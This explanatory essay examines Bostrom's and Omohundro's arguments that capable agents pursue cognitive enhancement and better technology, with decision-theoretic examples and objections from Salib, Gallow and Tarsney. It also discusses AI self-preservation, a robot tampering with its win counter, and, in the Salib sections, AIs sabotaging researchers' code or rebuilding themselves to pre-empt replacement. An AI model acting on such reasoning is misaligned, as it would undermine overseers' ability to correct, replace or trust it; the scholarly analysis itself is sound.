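# Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection as convergent instrumental goals in Bostrom's Superintelligence

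## Bostrom's thesis and Omohundro's basic AI drives

Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection are two of five goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to share, whatever else they want. They appear in chapter 7 of his *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans. Cognitive enhancement is an agent's improvement of its own rationality, intelligence or knowledge. Technological perfection is the search for more efficient ways of turning given inputs into outputs the agent values. Bostrom argues that a machine could have either goal without anyone programming it in. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to run a steelworks would both benefit from better judgement and better tools, and a sufficiently capable system of either kind could work that out for itself.

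### Predicting an agent with unknown aims

The argument depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. If someone saves for a deposit to buy a house where they can raise children, the deposit and the house are instrumental goals, and raising children is probably the final one.

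Decision theorists express the link through expected utility, which is the average of how good an act's possible outcomes are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is how much the agent values the outcome *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it does *a*. U represents the agent's final goals. An instrumental goal need not appear in U, because learning a skill or buying a tool matters only through P, by making outcomes that U already ranks highly more probable. An agent could therefore come to have goals that its designers never wrote down.

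Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on one beach. If that is right, an observer who knows only that a machine is very intelligent can infer very little about what it will ultimately try to do.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), the paper from which chapter 7 grew, describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. An observer can trust the designers to have installed the goal they intended. If the machine is a close copy of a human brain, the observer can look to that human's motives. The observer can also ask which instrumental reasons would arise under nearly any final goal. This last method requires no knowledge of the agent's final goals, and Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more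 intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has. Its predictions are fairly coarse, though, because a superintelligence might pursue a predictable instrumental goal through actions that no human would think of.

The entry *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes a visitor to a distant planet who finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by high-voltage superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know whether the builders were making cars or computers, but can infer that somebody built the structure for some purpose, because making almost anything efficiently involves moving materials, and pipes are a good way to do that.

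### The instrumental convergence thesis

In his paper's formal statement of the thesis, Bostrom claims that several instrumental values are convergent, in the sense that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and situations. He takes this to imply that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The book's version, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes it, replaces "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

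Just before formally stating the thesis, Bostrom puts it more boldly, as a claim about what "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue. "Many" is much weaker than "almost any", so a reader who remembers only the bolder version will take away a stronger thesis than the one Bostrom officially defends. The thesis also moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal by its usefulness alone, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contests whether the leading defences of the thesis establish a version strong enough to support the usual fears about AI.

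Bostrom lists five convergent values, and grants exceptions to them:

1. Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can still work towards its goal next year.
2. Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals from being changed. An agent that came to want something else would stop working for what it wants now.
3. Cognitive enhancement. Better decisions make success more likely.
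4. Technological perfection. Better methods get more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
5. Resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project.

The thesis covers both goals and situations, and something can be useful for many goals but in few situations, or the reverse. In a famine, nearly everybody would want a warehouse full of corn, whatever their goals, but at other times few people would have any use for it unless they could find a buyer. Computing hardware is useful in more situations, because a capable machine could almost always find something to compute. Social status falls somewhere in between. It helps people achieve most of their goals, and would presumably help an AI that lived among equals, but an AI able to overrule everyone else combined would gain little from being well regarded. That may be why status is not among Bostrom's five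 convergent instrumental values.

Bostrom's boldest examples assume a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals that can set global policy alone. He argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect whatever technologies let it shape the world to its preferences, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. Because these examples fix the agent's situation, only its goals vary. This makes convergence much easier to argue for than it is for an AI with competitors, an owner and a budget, so confidence in the first case does not justify the same confidence in the second.

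### Omohundro's argument from lasting changes

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two "pioneering papers" by Stephen Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving AI. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The clearest short version of the reasoning is in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008. His example throughout is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

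Omohundro defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any design, whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. Once Omohundro's chess robot is powerful enough, the actions open to it include changes to its own software and hardware. These changes have longer-lasting effects than ordinary actions. A better search algorithm or a faster way of learning helps the robot in every future game, while a good move helps it only in the current one.

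Suppose, for example, that the robot wins half its games, and could give up the time of ten games to rewrite its search and then win 55 per cent of the rest. If it has time for 1,000 games, it can expect 500 wins by simply playing and 544.5 by rewriting first. If it has time for only 50, it can expect 25 wins by playing and 22 by rewriting. Rewriting is worthwhile only if the robot has time for more than 110 games. Omohundro's systems have long futures and goals that never run out, so they are far past any such break-even point. Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that timing also matters, because an improvement in efficiency uses resources once but brings benefits over the system's whole lifetime, so the sooner the system makes it, the more it gains.

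A self-modification that subtly altered the robot's goals would make it act badly, by the standards of its present goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects the drive to self-improvement to make such systems study their own workings closely before changing anything. He also expects them to make their goals explicit, so that later versions, which will modify themselves in turn, keep pursuing the same goals.

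Omohundro derives the drive to rationality by asking what a system would find to improve. His simplest case is a circular preference. Somebody who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will keep driving between them, using up time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. He then appeals to the expected utility theorem, which began with the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s. In his version, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, updating its probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule, or it is open to losing resources with no compensating benefit. The older proofs began from axioms that a rational person had to accept. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) explains that he recast them because an AI that came about in some complicated way may not obey anybody's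 axioms, but will be worse off for breaking them.

Animals and people are also harmed by irrationality, yet many remain irrational. Omohundro explains this with the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection would weed out this behaviour if shiny bumpers were common, but it acts only on situations that actually occur. A system that can inspect its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, and would have an incentive to fix them if the repair did not take too many resources.

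The efficient use of resources follows from physics as much as from decision theory. Any computation or physical work uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can be put to work), and having more of these helps with almost any goal. A system can get more done by acquiring more resources or by wasting less. Omohundro's resource balance principle describes how to waste less. If an extra unit of memory would raise a robot's expected utility more than an extra unit of processing power, the robot should shift hardware from processing to memory until the marginal gains are equal. He applies the same rule to the size of hearts and lungs, and to which experiences are worth remembering. An encounter with a tiger is worth storing in full, while an experience that will never recur and teaches nothing can be forgotten.

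The argument is general because it doesn't depend on chess. *AI prediction case study 5* grants that an AI could acquire the drives this way, but finds that the stronger claim, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions.

### Six drives and five values

Omohundro's 2008 paper has six drives to Bostrom's five values, and the lists overlap without quite lining up.

| Omohundro's drive | Nearest of Bostrom's values |
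|---|---|
| To improve oneself | Cognitive enhancement |
| To be rational | Cognitive enhancement |
| To preserve one's utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| To keep one's measure of utility from corruption | None of its own; closest to goal-content integrity |
| To protect oneself | Self-preservation |
| To acquire resources and use them efficiently | Resource acquisition; for efficient use, technological perfection |

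The fourth drive concerns a danger specific to systems that measure their own success internally. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize its win counter could increase the counter directly instead of playing chess.

Bostrom's category of cognitive enhancement covers two of Omohundro's drives because Bostrom groups rationality, intelligence and knowledge together as things that improve decisions. Omohundro expects systems to become more rational as their resources grow, with full rationality acting as a kind of attractor for anything that improves itself. But Bostrom thinks some irrationality may not be worth removing.

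Technological perfection is harder to place. Part of it falls under the efficient use of resources, which is half of the sixth drive, and part under self-improvement, since a robot that redesigns its own hardware is doing engineering. Omohundro's earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Creativity overlaps with technological perfection, because he expects it to produce new algorithms, devices and processes. But it is also broader, since his 2007 talk describes it as a search for new subgoals that raise utility, from which music, love and poetry might also arise. The 2007 paper also puts some technological work under efficiency, including the optimisation of algorithms and the building of atomically precise structures. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a summary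 from a web forum where people discuss AI risk, puts the level of technology under acquisition instead, on the ground that it determines what a system can physically do.

Bostrom's own categories also overlap. His first example of technological perfection is a software agent that values more efficient algorithms because they let its mental functions run faster on the same hardware. This may well be cognitive enhancement too. The choice of label matters little, but anyone who counts the five values as five independent predictions is counting some of the evidence twice.

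Bostrom also dropped the word "drive". In a footnote he concedes that it is short and evocative, but objects that it suggests a felt urge that human willpower can sometimes resist. People would not normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in contemporary societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of a person's final goals. Omohundro did not mean a craving either; he says in the 2007 talk that an agent can go against a drive, at an economic cost. The two terms still treat exceptions differently. A drive in Omohundro's sense is present until something counteracts it, whereas an instrumental goal can disappear without being counteracted, as when a person moves to a country with no income tax and no longer has a reason to file.

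## Cognitive enhancement: when a better mind serves an agent's goals

Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement fits into three lines:

1. Improvements in an agent's rationality and intelligence tend to improve its decisions.
2. Better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are.
3. So agents of many kinds have an instrumental reason to improve their rationality and intelligence.

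Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement tends to improve an agent's decisions, and that better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its goals. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. The second premise is close to a truism, since a decision counts as better here only if it serves the agent's own goals. The first is less certain, because someone could learn a great deal about Byzantine coinage without ever making a better decision. The value of an improvement depends on which decisions it would change, and for information, at least, decision theorists can calculate that value exactly.

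### The value of information

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing well with a piece of information minus that of choosing well without it. For an observation with possible results *e*, and an agent choosing among acts *a*:

VOI = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

Here "max" means the expected utility of the best available act. In the first term, the agent picks the best act separately for each result, while in the second it picks one act without knowing the result.

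Suppose that exactly one of two routes to a goal will succeed, and the agent gives route A a 60 per cent chance and route B 40 per cent. Without more information, it should take A. Now suppose it can first run a test that correctly identifies the right route 80 per cent of the time, whichever route that is. If the test indicates A, the agent's confidence in A rises to about 86 per cent. If the test indicates B, its confidence in B rises to about 73 per cent, and it should switch. Following the test raises its chance of success by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to cure malaria or to make more paperclips.

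If the agent had started out 90 per cent confident in A, a result pointing to B would only have lowered that confidence to about 69 per cent. The agent would have taken A whatever the result, so the same test would have been worth nothing.

In the standard model the value of information can be zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the reasoning back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Write *f*(*a*, *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* given result *e*, multiplied by the probability of *e*. Good's proof then rests on a simple inequality:

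Σ max *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ max Σ *f*(*a*, *e*)

The sums run over the possible results. The left side describes an agent that looks before choosing, and the right side describes one that chooses without looking. The agent that looks could always ignore what it saw and choose as the other would, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless one act is best whatever the result.

The proof assumes that gathering evidence uses no resources, and that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and keep the same goals. Bostrom points out two further assumptions that often fail in practice: that the agent values knowledge only as a means, and that other agents cannot see into its mind. The agent must also have exact probabilities. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's result does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories now available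 for them.

Even where all these assumptions hold, the theorem covers only part of what Bostrom means by cognitive enhancement. Good's agent already reasons perfectly, so it can gain knowledge but cannot improve its reasoning. An agent that rewrites its own reasoning takes a greater risk, because it hands its later decisions to a system it may not be able to predict. Good's argument still applies when an improvement only supplies advice the agent can ignore, as a better search tool would, but not when the improvement replaces the part of the agent that makes decisions.

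Suppose that, instead of running the test, the agent rebuilds itself so that it picks the right one of the two routes 80 per cent of the time. But with probability *p*, the rebuilt agent will want something else and do nothing for the original goal. The chance of success is then 0.8 × (1 − *p*), which is above 0.60 only if *p* is below 0.25, so this large gain in competence would not be worth a one-in-three risk of changed goals.

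### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek forms of enhancement that are useless to it. One of his several examples concerns incoherent beliefs. If an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance and also gives no rain a 60 per cent chance, a bookmaker could sell it two tickets at 55 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. Each looks like a bargain to the agent, but together they cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and often use it to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability.

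Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and saves the effort of fixing them. This seems right for beliefs that rarely affect a decision. It is less convincing for incoherence that harms the agent even when no one exploits it, as in Omohundro's example of the driver who keeps circling between three cities.

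An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. In the example of the two routes, an adviser who was right 95 per cent of the time would leave the agent at least 92 per cent confident in the recommended route. If the 80 per cent test's errors were independent of the adviser's, the test could then never change the agent's choice, so it would be worth nothing. The agent still has to know that the adviser is reliable and is not pursuing some other goal.

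The most common exception probably arises from the resources that enhancement uses. Learning takes time and effort, and a larger mind needs more storage and processing. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use.

Some agents have final goals that involve not knowing certain things, like a reader who doesn't want to know who did it until the end of a detective novel. Others are better off ignorant because of how people would treat them if they knew. A negotiator who doesn't know the most a client would pay can't be pressed into revealing it.

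In this last kind of case, information can be harmful even when it is free and true. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives an example called Pay for Ignorance, about an AI that wants only paperclips. Yesterday, some people analysed its program and predicted whether, at the end of a game, it would hand over one paperclip for nothing in return. If they predicted that it would, they have already awarded it 100 paperclips. Their predictions are never wrong, and the AI knows this. Before its final choice, it can give up 90 paperclips to stop them from telling it what they predicted.

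Gallow's AI chooses whichever act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sure sign that it has been given 100 paperclips. If it knows the prediction, it will refuse, because handing over the paperclip would give it no new evidence and leave it with one fewer. But the predictors will have foreseen the refusal and awarded it nothing. If the AI works this out, it will give up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, because it expects to end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 that way and 0 if it learns the prediction.

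The AI would do much better if it could commit itself. If it resolved at the start to hand over the paperclip whatever it learned, and kept to this, it would save the 90 and finish with 99. Wheeler describes Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem always involve some hidden disadvantage to learning. The disadvantage here is that learning the prediction changes what the AI will do, and the predictors have already allowed for that. Pay for Ignorance is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent should want every piece of free information, but it also gives an agent that others can predict a strong reason to acquire the cognitive ability to stick to a plan. Nobody predicts people perfectly, but an AI's developers can inspect its program and run it again, so this exception may matter more for AIs than for humans.

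### The first superintelligence

Bostrom also describes a case in which an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The agent has fairly unbounded final goals, so it could always achieve more with more resources, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage that would let it shape the future of Earth-originating life and the accessible resources of the cosmos to its preferences.

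An agent with a modest goal would gain little from such a prize, except perhaps more certainty that it had achieved the goal. For an agent with unbounded goals, even a small improvement could justify great sacrifices. Suppose that its utility is proportional to the resources it controls, and that an enhancement would raise its chance of coming first from 10 to 11 per cent. If whoever comes first gets all the resources within reach, the enhancement is worth as much to the agent as a guaranteed 1 per cent of those resources.

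Bostrom presents this as a special case. It requires that a lead in intelligence turn into a decisive advantage, which rivals only slightly behind might be able to prevent. The pressure to improve quickly in a race also conflicts with goal-content integrity, which gives the agent a reason to check each change slowly, in case the version of itself that wins no longer wants what it wants now.

### Salib's objection

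In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) thinks that the danger of changed goals would usually be enough to stop an AI from improving itself. He argues that AIs able to improve themselves have reason to avoid creating anything more capable than themselves, including improved versions of themselves, and that such AIs will probably understand the danger. He also argues that if individual AIs did not want to be improved, they could cooperate to prevent it.

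Salib supports the first claim by applying a familiar argument to AIs as creators. The usual case for fearing a highly capable AI combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that nobody knows how to make such a system's goals match its creator's. This argument doesn't depend on the creator being human, so an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger.

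Salib thinks an AI that learned its goals through training can't solve this problem simply by giving its successor the same goals. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip, because that always earned the reward during training. The AI then trains a successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the original reward, but to the first AI, which values bending, it is a failure and a competitor for metal.

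Researchers have observed errors of this kind, called goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless. An AI that wanted to pass on a learned goal like this would first have to find it among billions of parameters, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably in their own systems.

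According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align an improved version with its present goals.

| Order in which the AI gains the abilities | What it does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk before gaining either of the others | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
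| Can improve itself, then sees the risk, then can align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Can improve itself, then can align, then sees the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Can align before gaining either of the others | Improves without stopping once it is able to | High |

He expects AIs to recognize the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, then solve alignment, because he thinks each is harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, humans would probably solve it soon too, so the orders he considers most dangerous are likely only in a fairly safe world. He predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability,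 "at least if the AIs have any say".

The ranking is plausible, but an agent that sees a risk may still not act on it. Many AI developers understand the argument for caution and keep building. Salib blames this partly on an arms race, and suggests that AIs could avoid one because there might be only a few of them, or because they could show one another their code. That is speculative, and the code would have to be readable enough to reveal what an AI was going to do. The difficulty of reading code that well is close to the problem that stopped the AI from aligning a successor.

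### Ways around the objection

Even if Salib is right about retraining, an AI has other ways to become more capable. The most obvious is to run the same program on faster hardware, which need not alter its goals. Salib answers that this improvement is limited and might require building a chip factory, which humans would notice. Salib adds that a very large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. A human mind running thousands of times faster, for example, would find the physical world frustratingly slow and would approach its problems differently.

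This answer is fairly weak. Approaching problems differently changes an agent's instrumental goals, and the agent has no reason to resist that if its final goals stay the same. An AI also wouldn't need its own factory if it could rent computers, and Salib says elsewhere in the paper that such an AI might obtain extra hardware over the internet.

Salib's argument is stronger when applied to copying. An AI that wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends would create a rival by copying itself, and training may well produce self-centred goals like this, since developers usually reward a system for what it does itself. The AI could reduce the danger by making copies that shut down after a single task. It could also gather information or build better tools without changing its own goals. Salib's objection therefore applies mainly to improvements that remake the agent, which excludes much of cognitive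 enhancement.

Simple goals may also be easier than complicated ones to preserve when an AI redesigns itself. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi, and whose goal was written explicitly in its program, might be able to prove that a redesigned version would want the same thing. Omohundro's chess robot would be in a similar position. This doesn't help an AI whose goals came out of training, because even a goal that takes three words to describe can be very hard to locate in a neural network. Where such proofs are possible, they are not reassuring, because caution about changing its own goals would hold back an AI with rich, humane values for longer than one that cared only about pi.

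Salib acknowledges that developers may also make the improvements regardless of what the AI wants. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was writing over 75 per cent of its production code, though about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in its growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors.

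This is poor evidence that AIs want to enhance themselves, since they are doing work their developers assigned. But it means AI could keep improving even if Salib is right about what AIs would choose. He suggests that unwilling AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

An AI that expected its developers to replace it might build its own successor, despite the risk that the successor would have different goals. In the example of the two routes, the agent had a 60 per cent chance of success if it stayed as it was, so it would rebuild itself only if the risk of changed goals was below 25 per cent. If imminent replacement cut its chance of success without rebuilding to 10 per cent, rebuilding would be worthwhile at any risk below 87.5 per cent.

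## Technological perfection: when better technology serves an agent's goals

Salib's worry about changed goals hardly applies when an agent improves a tool, such as a furnace, instead of its own mind, unless the tool is itself an AI with its own goals. So an agent that chose not to modify itself might still pursue technological perfection.

Besides the software agent that wants faster algorithms, Bostrom describes agents whose goals involve building things. Such an agent might want better engineering to make more kinds of structure, more quickly and reliably, with less energy and fewer or cheaper materials. The agent has to weigh these benefits against the effort and resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with the technology it already uses. The word "perfection" is a little misleading, since an agent has reason to stop improving a technology once the next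 improvement would take more effort and resources than it was worth.

### What the term covers

A better mind helps an agent choose well, while better technology helps it get more from whatever it chooses. In the earlier example, only one of two routes would succeed, and a test improved the agent's chances by helping it pick the right one. A vehicle that could get through on either route would make success certain without the agent learning anything new.

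This distinction does not hold when the technology is the agent's own software. According to a summary of Bostrom's chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an AI is likely to try to integrate new technology with itself because it is itself technological. A new computer would remain separate from a human engineer but may become part of an AI, and the worry about changed goals may then return.

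Resource acquisition is easier to separate from technological perfection. Buying a second sack of flour is resource acquisition, and wasting less of the first is technological perfection. But each makes the other more valuable. An agent that doubles both its resources and its output per unit produces four times as much. Better technology can also make resources easier to acquire, so a new mining drill could go under either heading.

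Bostrom (2009) also proposes a technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. It states that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, civilization will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. The conjecture could still be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult however long people worked on it, or nobody might ever get round to developing it.

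EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* lists the 2014 book among the works in which Bostrom proposes the conjecture, so a reader could easily confuse it with technological perfection. But the conjecture applies only where development continues, so an agent that stopped all research once it had what it needed would not be a counterexample. The conjecture also leaves open whether anyone will use a capability once it exists.

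### When research is worth its cost

Suppose an agent can turn each unit of some resource into one unit of what it values. Research would use up 20 units of the resource and raise output per unit by half.

| Units the agent starts with | Output without research | Output with research |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,470 |

The research pays only if the agent has more than 60 units to convert, since (60 − 20) × 1.5 = 60. In general, if research costs *c* and raises output by a fraction *g*, an agent with *R* units gains from it only when

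*R* > *c*(1 + *g*) / *g*

Later improvements are often smaller. If another 20 units of research would add only 1 per cent, the agent would need more than 2,020 units to justify it. An agent with 1,000 units would make the 50 per cent improvement and skip the 1 per cent one. Only an agent with an enormous amount to convert would have reason to bring a technology close to perfection.

The agent in this example always wants more output, so the only limit is how much it has to convert. An agent with a limited goal may be better off without the research. Suppose an agent with 100 units of resource wants exactly 30 units of output and would like to use as little of the resource as possible. Without research it uses 30 units. With research it uses 40, 20 for the research and 20 for production. But if it wants 110 units of output, it needs the research, which would let it make up to 120. The agent's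 reason to improve its technology therefore depends on how large its goal is compared with what it can already do, and even a modest goal may give it a strong reason if the goal is just out of reach.

Deadlines also weaken the case for pursuing better technology. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would be irrational for this AI because it would delay the delivery.

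Gallow objects to the reply that a superintelligence could do research so efficiently that the drawbacks would hardly matter. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This objection seems only partly right. If greater intelligence cut the resources needed for the research from 20 units to 2, the agent would need only 6 units to break even, even if its desires stayed the same. But some drawbacks don't shrink in this way. An AI that wanted to leave a valley undisturbed would object to a mine there however efficiently it could dig one.

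### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a small goal could keep acquiring resources after achieving it. In a note to his 2012 paper, he considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility would keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

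Bostrom makes this argument about resources, but it also applies to technology, since the agent could use better measuring instruments too. The argument depends heavily on his condition that acquiring the resources has no downside that matters to the agent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each round of checking and repair halves it. The first round adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06. If the agent minds the effort of each round as much as losing 0.1 percentage points of that chance, it stops after three rounds.

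The example shows that an agent with a small final goal may still pursue ambitious research, since it loses nothing by spending resources it has no other use for. But it has so little to gain that a slight preference for saving electricity could stop it, so this is a much weaker reason to expect technological development than an open-ended goal would be.

### The handloom weavers

A more efficient technology can still be bad for some of the people it affects. Bostrom's example is the mechanized loom, which made textile production more economically efficient. The Luddite handloom weavers expected it to make their skills obsolete, and he thinks they may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose it.

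Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week and sells it at 2 shillings a yard, earning 20 shillings. With a mechanized loom, the weaver could make 30 yards. If nobody else had one and the price held, this would bring in 60 shillings. But if such looms became common and the price fell to half a shilling, a weaver with one would earn 15 shillings and a weaver without one would earn 5. Leaving aside the price of the loom, every weaver would do better to have one, whatever the others did, but all of them would have been better off if nobody had invented it. People who bought cloth would benefit from the lower price.

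Bostrom says that technological perfection is widely convergent only in a special sense. One has to consider a technology in a particular social context and judge its costs and benefits by a specified agent's final values. An agent may want a technology for itself without wanting others to have it.

### Is the claim trivial?

This qualification makes the claim more accurate but may also make it empty. If better technology means whatever improves an agent's prospects on balance, by that agent's own values, then every agent has a reason to want it by definition. Bostrom's broad definition of technology in *The Future of Humanity* has the same problem, because it covers only what is useful. He suggests that technology could mean all "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

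Gallow makes a similar objection about power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is obviously useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Their usefulness is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to acquire candles or dance. Gallow doesn't specifically mention technology here, but the objection applies equally to any technology that is useful only because it is defined as having no costs.

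Tarsney answers that results of this kind can still be informative, because they bear on what an agent would give up. Suppose a new capability would let an agent do a little better at whatever it wants. Any agent that maximises expected utility and cares at all which outcome occurs would then run some risk to get it. For example, if the worst outcome has a utility of 0, and the agent expects a utility of 0.5 with its present tools and 0.6 with better ones, it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of the worst outcome to get the better tools, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

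This helps distinguish a power station from a birthday candle, since agents with very different goals would give up something for cheap energy, while few would give up anything for a candle. But Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely so clear-cut, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. In the research example, the agent could have put the 20 units straight into production, and an agent in a hurry might prefer that.

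The claim is more informative when it names a particular technology, but also easier to refute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a recent version of the thesis by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, which says that technological development is useful for "almost any final goal". The paper distinguishes being useful from being pursued, but even the claim of usefulness is much less credible for any single technology than for technology in general, which includes whatever would suit the goal. An AI calculating digits of pi would benefit from denser processors and from factories that could make them, but would have no obvious use for a loom. The best candidates are technologies with many uses, such as computing, energy and manufacturing, though even these would do little for an agent whose present tools already satisfy its goal.

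### What a singleton would build

Bostrom expects a singleton, which has no significant rivals, to build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that can repair and replicate themselves. He also expects molecular nanotechnology, or some still more capable way of manufacturing physical objects, to be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) explains that a von Neumann probe could travel to a planet, build a manufacturing base there and launch more probes to other planets and stars.

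Because the probes copy themselves, the singleton would have to build only one. If every probe launched two more, the fortieth generation after the first would number about a trillion. In terms of the research example, the initial outlay of resources is fixed, while the amount to convert is a large part of the observable universe, assuming that nobody else lives there. Bostrom argues that the probes could be worthwhile even for a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet, because it could use distant resources to build defences for the planet and computers to work out better uses for it.

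He nevertheless gives five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

1. It foresees no use for the technology.
2. Development would cost too much compared with the expected benefit, perhaps because the singleton heavily discounts the future.
3. One of its final values requires it to avoid that line of development.
4. It isn't certain that it will remain stable, and the technology could threaten its stability or make a collapse more destructive.
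5. It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even if breaking it would now be convenient.

Discounting can matter a lot for projects as slow as space colonization. If a singleton values each year's benefits 1 per cent less than the previous year's, a benefit 1,000 years away must be more than 20,000 times as large as the cost today to justify it. But Bostrom points out that such an agent wouldn't necessarily stop expanding once it had started, because discounting reduces the present value of a future launch's cost as well as its benefit.

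The concern about stability could apply even to a technology that is useful and takes few resources to develop. A world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels, or that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce if the government ever dissolved. Even a singleton could face rivals later, so it may have to consider who else could use what it invents.

### How rivals change the reasoning

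Competition can force an agent to develop technology it would rather do without. Bostrom observes in the shorter chapter that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton doesn't face this pressure, so it doesn't need to develop weapons merely because someone else might. The weavers were in a similar position to the countries, since each needed a loom more urgently once the others had one.

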